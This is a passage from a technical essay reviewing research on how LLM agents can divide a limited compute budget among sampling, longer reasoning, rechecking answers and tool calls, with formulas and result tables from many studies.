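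Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 3.4 points in accuracy on MATH-500 with an average budget of at most four samples. The selector was a later model, Gemini 3 Flash, so an agent would also have to pay for that model's judgments.

These budgets count responses, but responses to hard questions are often longer. When Zuo and Zhu matched token use on LiveCodeBench, their method still beat an equal split. The agent also has to wait for each round to finish before starting the next. Generating up to eight responses per question in each round reduces the waiting, but with a tight budget it brings the results closer to those of an equal split.

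Solving one question can also raise the gain from sampling another. The 2026 follow-up's method, *Evolving In-Context Demonstrations*, takes the model's answers to the three most similar solved questions and adds them to the prompt for an unsolved one. On GPQA-Diamond, prompts built from similar questions raised coverage with eight samples from 85.9% to 87.9%. The main tests used the answer key to decide which questions were solved, but the method also beat an equal split in a test where 5% of the checker's verdicts were deliberately wrong. Similarly, a research agent could show the model how it found Norway's register before it searches for Sweden's.

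### Setting the number of samples in advance

An agent that can't wait for several rounds has to decide how many samples each question gets before it takes any. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, train a classifier to make this choice. They first collect 48 responses to each training question and estimate the accuracy of a majority vote with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 samples. With λ as the price of a sample, the best number for question x is

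b*(x) = the b that maximises Acc(x, b) − λb

where Acc(x, b) is the accuracy with b samples. They adjust λ until the average number of samples fits the budget. This gives one sample both to questions the model reliably solves and to those it can't solve, and saves the larger numbers for questions in between.

This allocation isn't always optimal, although Zhai and colleagues describe it as exactly optimal. When options come in whole units, there may be no penalty per unit of budget that produces the best choice, as the earlier knapsack example showed. The error is usually small when many questions share a budget.

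For a new question, the agent doesn't have 48 responses, so the classifier predicts b* from 16 features. Most are simple properties of the text, such as its length and whether it contains fractions. Limited to an average of three samples per question, DeepSeek-V3 scored 57.5% on 200 MATH problems, compared with 58.6% for an oracle given the accuracy of every option. It scored 51.7% when every question got the same number of samples.

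That fixed baseline was weak because it used two samples, the largest available number within the limit. A vote between two samples is no better than a single sample, since any disagreement is a tie. A fairer baseline, which assigned sample counts at random with an average of about three, scored 53.4%. The classifier beat it by 4.1 points with slightly fewer samples.

The classifier may also do worse on new questions. Its score varied by only about 0.1 points between three random splits of the data. Scores from 40 held-out questions should vary by several points, so these scores probably include training questions. In a separate test on held-out data, the classifier matched the oracle's choice 82% of the time, compared with 91–99% in the main results. Classifiers that gave almost every question one sample matched the oracle's choice about 75% of the time. The sample counts also leave out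 an extra language model call that produces one of the 16 features.

### Deciding how long to reason

Wan and colleagues also set a price on compute, but they use it to choose a token limit for each question. Their response curve has a threshold, τ, below which reasoning is worth nothing:

φ(t) = α(t − τ)e^(−β(t − τ)) if t is at least τ, and 0 otherwise

Here t is the number of tokens, α is how steeply the value rises after the threshold, and β is how quickly the gains fade. Setting the marginal gain equal to the shadow price λ gives

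t* = τ + (1/β)[1 − W(λe/α)]

where e is Euler's number and W is the Lambert W function, which standard numerical software can calculate. The agent must then check that φ(t*) is greater than λt*. Otherwise the answer isn't worth the tokens it takes to reach it, including those below the threshold, and the question should get none.

For example, let β be 1/200, choose α so that the curve peaks at a value of 1, and set the price at 0.001 per token. The agent then spends 166 tokens beyond the threshold on every question it attempts, which gives each answer a value of 0.98. If the threshold is 300 tokens, the answer takes 466 tokens at a total price of 0.47, which is less than its value, so the question is worth attempting. If the threshold is 1,000 tokens, the total price of 1,166 tokens is 1.17, which is more than the answer's value, so the agent should abandon the question.

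Wan and colleagues' system, CLEAR, uses the same α and β for all questions in a batch. It predicts only τ, using a small model trained on the lengths of the main model's solutions. CLEAR therefore favours questions with short expected solutions, without estimating whether those solutions will be right.

The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mixture of 500 mathematics problems. The oracle knows the length of each solution in advance.

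| Average tokens per question | Equal split | In proportion to predicted length | Shortest predicted first | CLEAR | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.0% | 0.6% | 14.2% | 14.6% | 19.0% |
| 512 | 12.4% | 4.6% | 15.6% | 16.4% | 21.6% |
| 1,024 | 17.4% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 23.6% |
| 2,048 | 21.6% | 22.8% | 22.8% | 22.8% | 26.0% |

With 256 tokens per question, giving more tokens to longer problems was worse than an equal split, because it left too few for the short problems and still not enough for the long ones. Most of the improvement came from abandoning the longest problems. A greedy rule that took the shortest predicted solutions first came within a point of CLEAR at every budget, so a builder could start with that rule and skip the Lambert function.

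CLEAR helped much less on a newer Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. Across four mixtures of problems and two budgets, it beat an equal split by 0.2 to 2.4 points. With 4,096 tokens per question on the balanced mixture, it scored 26.8%, below the 28.0% from dividing tokens in proportion to predicted length.

The test also favours abandonment. The model always picked its most likely next token, so a limit could only cut a solution off or leave it unchanged, which made each question's true curve a single step. An agent that adapts its reasoning to a visible budget may lose less from an equal split. Wan and colleagues also list 12,500 MATH problems, the size of the whole dataset, as training data for the length predictor, so the training data may include some of the test problems.

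### Splitting compute within one task

The same choice arises within a single task that has several parts. *Plan and Budget* (Lin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a small Llama model to break a question into subquestions and rate their difficulty. Each subquestion's share of the tokens is proportional to its difficulty rating multiplied by a weight for its position. Most of the weighting schedules favour early subquestions, on the theory that the model is least certain while it is still choosing an approach. The limits are advisory, because they are only stated in the main model's prompt.

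Lin and colleagues also derive an optimal split, assuming that spending b tokens on a subquestion leaves an uncertainty of c/b^β. They don't use it because estimating c and β for each subquestion would take too many samples. The formula as printed is correct only if β is the same for all subquestions.

On MATH-500, most of their token savings came from having a limit and a plan. A 70-billion-parameter reasoning model used 2,287 tokens per problem with no limit and 1,811 with one overall limit. Adding the plan reduced this to 1,661, and dividing the limit equally among the subquestions reduced it to 1,575. The schedules that used difficulty and position reduced it to between 1,469 and 1,558. Accuracy was similar throughout. The counts include the tokens used for planning, which many allocation studies leave out.

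Allocation may matter more on TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under many constraints. The same model passed 29.7% of the time when difficulty alone determined each subquestion's share of the budget, and 32.7% with a schedule that strongly favoured early subquestions. But the margins of error were two to three points, and a 32-billion-parameter model did no better with that schedule than with difficulty alone. The evidence for giving early subquestions more of the budget is therefore weak.

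*AgentTTS* chooses a model and a number of samples for each stage of a pipeline. After sampling, the same model combines the responses into one answer. In a pipeline that retrieves documents and then answers a question from them, retrieval gained most from a large model. If the retrieved documents were good and the budget was small, several samples from a small model were better for the answering stage.

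Better retrieval also reduced the number of samples the next stage needed. Retrieval quality here is an F1 score, which combines the share of relevant material the system finds with the share of its results that are relevant. At an F1 of about 0.80, an 8-billion-parameter answering model reached its best performance with 10 samples. At 0.60 it needed 20, and at 0.35 it was still improving at 90. An agent that sets the two budgets separately could therefore generate many extra answers to make up for a poor search, when a better search would have used less compute.

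AgentTTS finds an allocation by having a language model propose combinations, running them on 50 training examples and using the results to propose better ones. On 500 test examples from one question-answering dataset, its choice scored 72%, compared with 70% for the best rival methods. It only tied with the best rival on the other five datasets. Its advantage in speed was clearer, as the search on the first dataset took 2.5 hours, compared with 8.3 hours for the fastest successful rival. Searching once makes sense for a pipeline that will run many times, but every question then gets the same allocation.

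### What the comparisons leave out

The studies differ in how much of the work of estimating difficulty they include in the budget:

| Study | Basis for the allocation | Is that work in the reported budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | 2,048 samples per question | No |
| Zuo and Zhu | Scores of the samples so far | The samples are, but the scorer's work isn't |
| Zhai and colleagues | 48 responses per training question, then a classifier | No |
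| Wan and colleagues | Solution lengths from training questions, then a predictor | No |
| Lin and colleagues | A small model's plan and difficulty ratings | Yes |
| *AgentTTS* | Trial runs of the whole pipeline | No |

The one-off work of training matters little if an agent will handle thousands of similar tasks, but much more if it has twenty unfamiliar findings and 50,000 tokens. The classifier and the length predictor were also trained and tested on the same kind of mathematics problems, and an agent's next job may be quite different.

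The comparisons are good evidence against an equal split when the budget is tight, the subtasks vary widely in difficulty and the agent can check its answers reliably. They are weaker evidence about current frontier models, because most of the models tested were small or are now well behind the leaders. The studies that divide compute among separate questions also weight every question equally, but a company may care far more about Germany's sales than Luxembourg's.

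The heat-pump agent has no answer key, so it would have to use agreement between samples to decide when to stop. Zuo and Zhu's method can do this, for example by removing a question once more than half of its responses agree. But agreement can't reveal an error that all the samples share, which is also a limitation of checking one country repeatedly.

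## Deciding when to recheck an answer

Samples that agree can all share one error, and a recheck can share it too. The risk depends on how much the check has in common with the first answer. A recheck can take four forms:

- The same model reviews its answer in the same conversation, with its earlier reasoning still in view.
- The same model starts afresh, and either reviews only the finished answer or solves the problem again without seeing it.
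- A different model reviews the answer.
- An external test, such as running the code or opening a cited link, brings in evidence that no model wrote.

To repair a wrong answer, a reviewer has to reject it and then find the right one. If it rejects 30% of wrong answers and half of its replacements are right, the repair rate is 15%. Both figures tend to be lower when a model reviews its own answers, because it tends to approve its mistakes and to repeat them when it tries again.

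### The first tests of self-correction

In early studies, models seemed to improve their answers considerably by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains arose because the systems used the answer key to stop revising once an answer was right, so they could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.1% after one round of review and 74.7% after two. GPT-4's accuracy without the key fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then 89.0%.

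Huang and colleagues also pointed out that reviewing an answer uses tokens that could instead generate more samples. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers for two rounds, they produced nine responses per problem and scored 83.0%. A majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

Those models are long out of date, but the two objections still apply to any claim about rechecking. The system must not have access to the right answer, and rechecking should be compared with another use of the same budget.

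### Repair and damage rates in newer models

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models review their own answers without outside help. They report repairs and damage as shares of all questions, so the rates in the table are calculated from those figures. For example, on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Gemini 3 Pro first got 16% of answers wrong, then changed 4.0% of all answers from wrong to right. Its repair rate was therefore 4/16, or 25%. SAT problems ask for values that satisfy a logical formula, and HLE is a set of expert-level questions.

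| Model and task | Wrong at first | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 24% | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 16% | 25% | 3.5% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH | 61% | 11% | 8% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 66% | 16% | 27% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 65% | 20% | 38% | 66% |

Self-review worked best on SAT, where a model can check an answer by substituting the values into the formula. The same model, Haiku, did more harm than good when it reviewed its answers on BBEH, so the two rates depend on the task as well as the model.

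For Gemini 3 Pro on BBEH, the break-even error probability is 0.035/(0.25 + 0.035), or 12%, so the agent should leave alone any answer less likely than that to be wrong, even if rechecking uses no budget. If a recheck uses budget worth 2% of a right answer, the threshold rises to 19%. That is above the model's average error rate of 16%, so the agent should recheck only the answers it has some reason to doubt. With Haiku's rates on BBEH, the agent should recheck only answers that are at least 66% likely to be wrong.

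In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models without extended reasoning improved 233 answers and worsened 342 when they corrected their own work. Self-correction lowered accuracy by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, as the break-even rule would predict. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had reported a problem that didn't exist.

Rechecking seems especially likely to spoil a correct finding that a question can't be answered. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), a GPT model prompted by a user to look again kept more than 99% of its right answers to answerable questions, but 10–14% of its right answers to unanswerable questions became wrong. If the heat-pump agent has correctly reported that a country publishes no data, a recheck may replace that report with an invented figure.

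### Reflection inside reasoning models

Reasoning models usually review their work before giving a final answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight such models, and counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is a poor way to allocate a limited budget.

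Longer reflection can also make an answer worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 80 cases where a 32-billion-parameter model got a competition problem right with a smaller token limit and wrong with a larger one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly abandoned a correct answer. In one counting problem, it reached the correct total of 220, then changed it to 198 after reasoning that it might have overcounted.

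Some newer models gain more from reflection, at least on unusual tasks. On the Chinese picture puzzles in *AhaPro* (2026), Qwen 3.8 Max repaired 23 of 101 wrong first answers while reasoning and spoiled 6 of 101 right ones. At those rates, reflection repairs more answers than it spoils only when more than 21% of first answers are wrong. Qwen 3.7 Plus repaired only 20 of 203 wrong first answers.

If a model has already checked its answer, fewer errors remain for it to catch in a further check. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, suggest that this is why self-checks added almost nothing for the strongest reasoning models they tested. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

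### Errors that the check shares

A model may fail to correct its own error because it doesn't check for it or because it lacks the knowledge to fix it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier text. Fourteen models without reasoning training reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the error was in their own text. For example, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error was in the user's message would do so about 28% of the time when the same error was in its own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap, so the models had the necessary knowledge but weren't using it.

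However, Tsui had planted those errors. When the models checked their own real mistakes, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3–10.8%. Presenting an answer as somebody else's work therefore helps a model catch easily recognisable slips, but helps much less with the errors it actually makes.

The evidence for rechecking work in a new session is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Reviews in a new session that saw only the finished work had an F1 score of 28.6%, not significantly different from the 27.1% for a single review in the original session. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, clearly worse than the new session, but the language of the review also differed between the two. The new-session reviews found only 27% of the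 planted errors, and more than two thirds of the problems they reported didn't match a planted error, so an agent that acted on every report would make many needless changes.

Solving the problem again without seeing the first answer doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small vision models on medical image questions. The models approved 71.0% of wrong answers. When they solved the same questions again with the wrong answer hidden, they repeated the error or gave a compatible answer 79.0% of the time. At most about 21% of fresh attempts could therefore correct the error.

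Approval from a checker that misses most errors is weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the checker approves every right answer and 71% of wrong ones. After approval, the answer still has a 23% chance of being wrong.

Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They had the model identify a visual detail that would distinguish the answer from an alternative, then examine the image for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had approved, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. The heat-pump agent could similarly check whether the notes to the Polish table mention air conditioners, which is easier to settle than whether the Polish figure is right.

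### Using a different model

Jin and colleagues also found that every model was more likely to approve its own errors than those of other models. The effect is large enough that a model that approved half of other models' wrong answers would approve 70–90% of its own comparable ones.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how much a checker helps when the agent keeps sampling until the checker approves an answer. They defined verifier gain as the highest accuracy the agent can reach this way minus the solver's own accuracy. If a solver is right 60% of the time and a checker approves 90% of right answers, the gain is 17 points when the checker also approves 40% of wrong answers, but only 3 points when it approves 80% of them. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family than the solver and smallest when a model checked its own answers.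 The gain fell as the solver's and checker's answers became more alike.

Models from different developers don't necessarily make independent errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models often give the same wrong answer, and more accurate models do so more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Before paying for a second model, a builder should check how often it repeats the first model's known errors.

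### External tests

A reliable external test can keep the damage rate at zero, as the answer key did in the early studies. It can also show where the error is. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often failed to find errors they could correct once given the location.

An agent may do better to use a test only to decide whether to try again, without showing the model its failed attempt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that code models below 7 billion parameters did better, with fewer tokens, when they wrote a new program than when they repaired the old one. The old program anchored them to the same approach, and seeing the test output helped them no more than being told only that the program was wrong. For agents that write robot-control code, *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) found that the recovery rate after a failure was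 45 percentage points lower when the model reflected on the failure and repaired its program than when it made a fresh attempt. The two methods used different instructions, so the old code may not fully explain the gap. On a large codebase, starting again would use far more tokens than it does on these short programs.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, warns that tests written by a model can carry the same mistake as the code it wrote alongside them. A model may also ignore the results of a sound test. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models used a tool that checked whether cited web links worked. With GPT-5.1, 0.6% of the links in the final answers were dead. GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, for up to 14 rounds, and ended with 7.5%. This is a failure of control rather than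 monitoring, because the tool had already flagged the links. Ordinary code could fix it by deleting every flagged link.

Outside evidence can help with factual answers too. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and made 7.5% of its right ones wrong when it wrote and answered its own verification questions. With a method that looks up evidence, it corrected 47.1% and made 4.5% wrong, which lowers the break-even error probability from 16% to 9%.

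### Sampling, self-correction and revision compared

Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, compared several ways to spend extra tokens on the same questions. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its thinking turned off. It answered HotpotQA questions and checked FEVER claims by searching Wikipedia, and used a calculator for GSM8K. Starting from a single attempt, Simhadri tested four additions:

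- revision, where the model reviews one attempt and may rewrite the answer, but makes no new tool calls
- a vote among three attempts
- synthesis, where the model reads three attempts and writes a final answer
- self-correction, where the model criticises a failed attempt and tries again, up to seven times.

The table shows accuracy, with average tokens per question in brackets.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
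|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 38.3% (9,162) | 62.2% (3,508) | 75.7% (3,720) |
| Revision | 39.2% (12,399) | 63.7% (5,996) | 85.9% (4,752) |
| Vote | 44.4% (27,846) | 63.3% (10,752) | 79.2% (11,434) |
| Synthesis | 42.8% (35,398) | 66.7% (15,037) | 87.7% (13,945) |
| Self-correction | 46.0% (46,567) | 78.4% (18,715) | 84.7% (5,676) |

On GSM8K, revision gained 10.2 points and used about 1,000 extra tokens per question. Synthesis used about 9,200 more tokens and gained another 1.8 points, or 0.2 points per 1,000 tokens. An agent with many such problems and a shared budget should therefore revise as many answers as it can before using synthesis on any.

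Revision hardly helped on HotpotQA, where many failures came from searches that never found the necessary facts. In one run, revision solved 12 of the 321 questions that the single attempt had missed and missed 8 of the 179 that the single attempt had solved. That suggests a repair rate of 3.7%, a damage rate of 4.5% and a break-even error probability of 54%. These figures are rough because the two methods ran separately, so some answers may have changed by chance.

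The self-correction results are too favourable because the system used the answer key to stop as soon as it was right, a problem Huang and colleagues had identified three years earlier. An agent without the key would use more tokens and change some right answers to wrong ones. Even with the key, the agent wasted many of its tokens. In one HotpotQA run, the 50 questions that used the most tokens, a tenth of the set, took more than 30% of the total, and the agent got only 4 of them right.

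Simhadri also compared the methods at equal total budgets afterwards, by sorting each method's questions from the fewest tokens to the most and counting how many fit within the budget. No agent worked under a limit or knew in advance which questions would use few tokens. The comparison therefore shows how many tokens the methods use, but doesn't test how well an agent would divide a budget.

### Repeated checks

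If the repair rate r and damage rate d stay constant, each round closes a fraction r + d of the gap between current accuracy and its ceiling, r/(r + d). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* found that, for older models, the rates measured in a single round were good predictors of accuracy over five rounds. At Gemini 3 Pro's rates on BBEH, three successive rounds would add 1.1, 0.8 and 0.5 points.

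Gains can fall faster than that when the remaining errors are harder. In *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026), the agent solved about 62% of tasks on the first attempt, and the total rose to 70% after the second, 75% after the third, and 79% after the fifth. The second attempt solved 21% of the remaining tasks, the third 17%, and the fourth and fifth about 8% each. After the third attempt, the agent mostly repeated earlier plans with small changes. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tested up to three rounds of correction on two small Qwen models. The first round brought most of the improvement, and later rounds brought none when the system accepted only changes that raised a quality score.

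Repeated switching between answers is one sign that checking no longer improves accuracy. Once accuracy reaches its ceiling, checks spoil as many right answers as they fix wrong ones, so answers keep changing while accuracy stays the same. If an answer goes from A to B and back to A, another round of the same check mostly determines which one the agent stops on. The agent should track changes in its final answers and ignore those within a single piece of reasoning, because *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found about three brief flips per piece of reasoning on multiple-choice and numerical questions. A very high rate of change is also suspicious. In the word game Codenames, Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

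A check can also fail by approving everything, which uses tokens without changing any answer. Jin and colleagues ran a five-round loop of checking and correction, after which 67–96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong but had been approved. The loop corrected only 1.5–5.9%. A builder can test for this problem by giving the checker a few of the model's real past errors. Planted errors are a weaker test because models catch them more easily.

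A model can sometimes decide when to stop better than a simple rule can. *TUMIX* (2025) tested this in a system where several agents refine their answers together. The system did better when a model decided when to stop, after at least two rounds, than when it stopped once the majority answer had stayed the same for two rounds. When one kind of check is no longer worthwhile, the agent can still try another that shares fewer errors with the first answer, if the expected gain exceeds the shadow price.

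### Measuring the two rates

A builder can measure both rates on the random sample of past subtasks used to fit a predictor of gain. The agent should recheck every answer once, with the same prompt, tools and context that it will use in practice, and without access to the known answers. The builder also needs two controls, one in which the agent is asked for the answer again without the recheck instruction, and one in which it uses the same number of tokens to sample new answers.

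Anyone who uses published rates instead should check what the counts were divided by. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), like Stav and colleagues, divides both counts by all answers, which makes damage look small when few answers were right initially.

The first control comes from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), which replayed conversations with and without a line of pushback from the user. On moral questions, stating the opposite opinion raised the rate at which GPT-5 mini changed its answer by 38 percentage points, while expressing mild doubt raised it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. A small change to the recheck prompt can therefore change both rates, so rates measured with one prompt may not hold for another. The effect of stating an opposite opinion was also about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers were divided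 than on those where it always answered the same way. With enough data, a builder should measure the rates separately for confident and doubtful answers.

A sample of 500 is a reasonable start. Suppose 100 of the first answers are wrong and the recheck repairs 25 of them, while it spoils 14 of the 400 right ones. The repair rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18–34%, and the damage rate is 3.5%, with an interval of about 2–6%. The break-even error probability depends on the ratio d/r. With R repairs and D spoiled answers, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

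√[(1 − r)/R + (1 − d)/D]

This is 0.31 in the example, so the break-even point is 12%, with an interval of 7–21%. A sample of 2,000 with the same rates would narrow the interval to 9–16%. The agent can confidently leave answers below the interval alone and recheck those above it, if the recheck uses little of the budget. Within the interval, a wrong decision loses little on average, because the expected gain from rechecking is close to zero near the break-even point.

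Small samples are most misleading when they contain no damage. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 rechecked its classifications of astronomical events and spoiled none of its right answers. But judging by the figures for the version without extended thinking, only about 13 of that version's first answers were right. With a sample that small, the true damage rate could still be 20%.

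## Deciding when to call a tool

A tool call can supply facts that rechecking and longer reasoning can't, but it adds the risk that the result is about the wrong thing and the model uses it instead of its own correct answer.

A tool call often draws on several budgets at once. If the heat-pump agent has separate limits on tokens and searches, the cost k in the repair-and-damage rule adds up both at their shadow prices:

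k = (price per token × tokens) + (price per search × searches)

Suppose reading a result takes 4,000 tokens, every 1,000 tokens could produce 0.005 correct answers elsewhere, and one search from the quota could produce 0.03. Then k is 4 × 0.005 + 0.03 = 0.05, and the agent should search only if it expects to gain more than 0.05 correct answers by doing so. When few searches remain, each one is worth more, so longer reasoning may be the better choice even for a question that a search would help more.

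### Necessity, utility and affordability

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the decision into three parts. Necessity is whether the model's answer would be inadequate without the tool. Utility is the gain from using the tool, and affordability is whether that gain justifies the resources the call uses.

The researchers ran each question without the tool, with the tool required, and with the model free to choose. If s₀ is the score without the tool and s₁ is the score with it, the gain is s₁ − s₀. With at most K calls, the best allocation gives one call to each of the K questions with the largest positive gains, or leaves some calls unused if fewer than K questions have a positive gain.

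The study covered seven models, a web search tool and a calculator. In the main search task, each model wrote a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations. The score is the share of the paragraph's factual claims that a GPT-4o checker with web access judged correct. The table gives the scores for four of the models and, in brackets, the share of questions on which each model searched. The last column shows the score from choosing the better of the first two runs for each question.

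| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

For gpt-oss-120b, Wu and colleagues sorted the answers into low, middle and high accuracy. Without search, 350 answers were low or middle and 150 were high. Search moved 154 of the 350 (44%) to a higher group and 8 to a lower one, but it also moved 48 of the 150 (32%) to a lower group. If all these moves matter equally, searching breaks even when an answer has about a 43% chance of being low or middle, before counting the resources the search uses.

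One of the answers that search spoiled was about "Sky Blue". Without search, gpt-oss-120b described the colour and scored 1. With search, it got pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and a women's team in New Jersey. It wrote about the two teams and scored 0.58.

Stronger models can have more correct answers for a tool call to spoil. On 314 short factual questions, GPT-5.5 was right 65% of the time without search and 57% with it, and at least one of the two runs was right on 76% of the questions. Search therefore corrected about 31% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 29% of its right ones. The tool returned at most five titles and snippets, and the researchers capped the model's output at 512 tokens, so an agent that reads full pages may gain more.

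A tool that gives exact answers helps only if the model can use it correctly. With a calculator, GPT-5.5's accuracy at squaring very large numbers rose from 81% to 100%, but Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on word problems with large numbers fell from 18% to 2%. Llama still chose to use the calculator on 97% of those problems.

### Why the hindsight score is out of reach

Wu and colleagues describe the hindsight score as an upper bound, because no agent can see both results before choosing. Chance also inflates the score, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run. If search had no effect and each run was independently right 85% of the time, taking the better of two runs would give a hindsight score of about 98%, even though no way of choosing when to search could do better than 85%.

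Chance probably accounts for less than that in real runs, which aren't independent because a model knows some subjects well every time. A builder can measure the effect of chance by running the agent twice without the tool and scoring the better run for each question. Only the part of the hindsight score above this baseline is evidence that the tool itself could help.

### Spending a limited number of calls

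Wu and colleagues then gave the models a budget of $10,000 for the 500 questions and varied the price of a search. The questions came one at a time, and searches beyond the budget didn't count towards the score. When the prompt included the number of searches remaining, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still tended to exceed the limit. When it included only the price, the total budget and the number of searches so far, every model failed to control its spending. Ordinary code should therefore calculate how many searches remain and enforce the limit.

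The models were also poor at choosing the questions where searching would help most. Random choice is a fairer baseline than the ideal allocation, which uses the results of all 500 questions, while the models had to decide about each question before seeing the next. The table shows scores when the models could search on at most 40% of the questions. The random column is calculated from each model's average gain. The need predictor is a hidden-state probe that assigns searches to the questions with the greatest predicted need.

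| Model | Never search | Random 40% | Model decides | Need predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Qwen3-30B-IT, Gemma and Llama did about as well as random choice because they search on almost every question when free to decide, so their budget goes to whichever questions come first. gpt-oss-120b chose best, reaching 0.72 with searches on only 30% of the questions. The need predictor improved on the choices of the other five models. For Mistral, however, it was no better than random, with an AUROC of only 0.55.

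Wu and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the gain directly, with less success. For gpt-oss-120b on the main task, the AUROC was 0.78 for need and 0.69 for gain. Need depends only on the model and the question, and the hidden state contains evidence about both. The gain also depends on what the search will return and how the model will use it. Adding a description of the tool to the classifier's input didn't reliably help, since the description doesn't include what a particular search will return, such as results about football for "Sky Blue".

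Need is a good substitute for gain only if the tool usually helps where there is need. On another 500 questions from real users, search lowered gpt-oss-120b's average score from 0.53 to 0.45. Using the need predictor to trigger searches on 68% of the questions gave a score of 0.50, worse than never searching, while letting the model decide when to search gave 0.57. A builder should measure a tool's average gain on each type of subtask before using need to ration it.

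### Showing the agent its remaining balance

Raising an agent's tool-call limit may achieve little if the agent stops long before reaching it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of web questions that require persistent searching. The agent could make up to 100 searches and open up to 100 pages per question, but averaged only 14 searches and 1.4 pages. It often stopped because it concluded that it had found the answer or was stuck.

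Budget Tracker adds a short guideline on how to spend at different budget levels, then shows the calls used and remaining after every tool result. With limits of 10 searches and 10 pages, it raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%. The ordinary agent achieved roughly the same accuracy, 12.6%, with limits of 100, but the tracker's total cost for tokens and calls was 31% lower. When both had limits of 10, the tracker raised the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents per question, and it improved results partly by getting the agent to do more.

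The largest improvement came on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, with Gemini 3 Flash. Under a limit of 50 calls, the tracker raised the share of bugs fixed from 36.8% to 55.4%, while the average number of calls stayed at about 46. With a limit of 70, the share rose from 63.0% to 70.0%. A likely reason is that many runs needed close to 50 calls, and an agent that couldn't see the limit reached it with its work unfinished.

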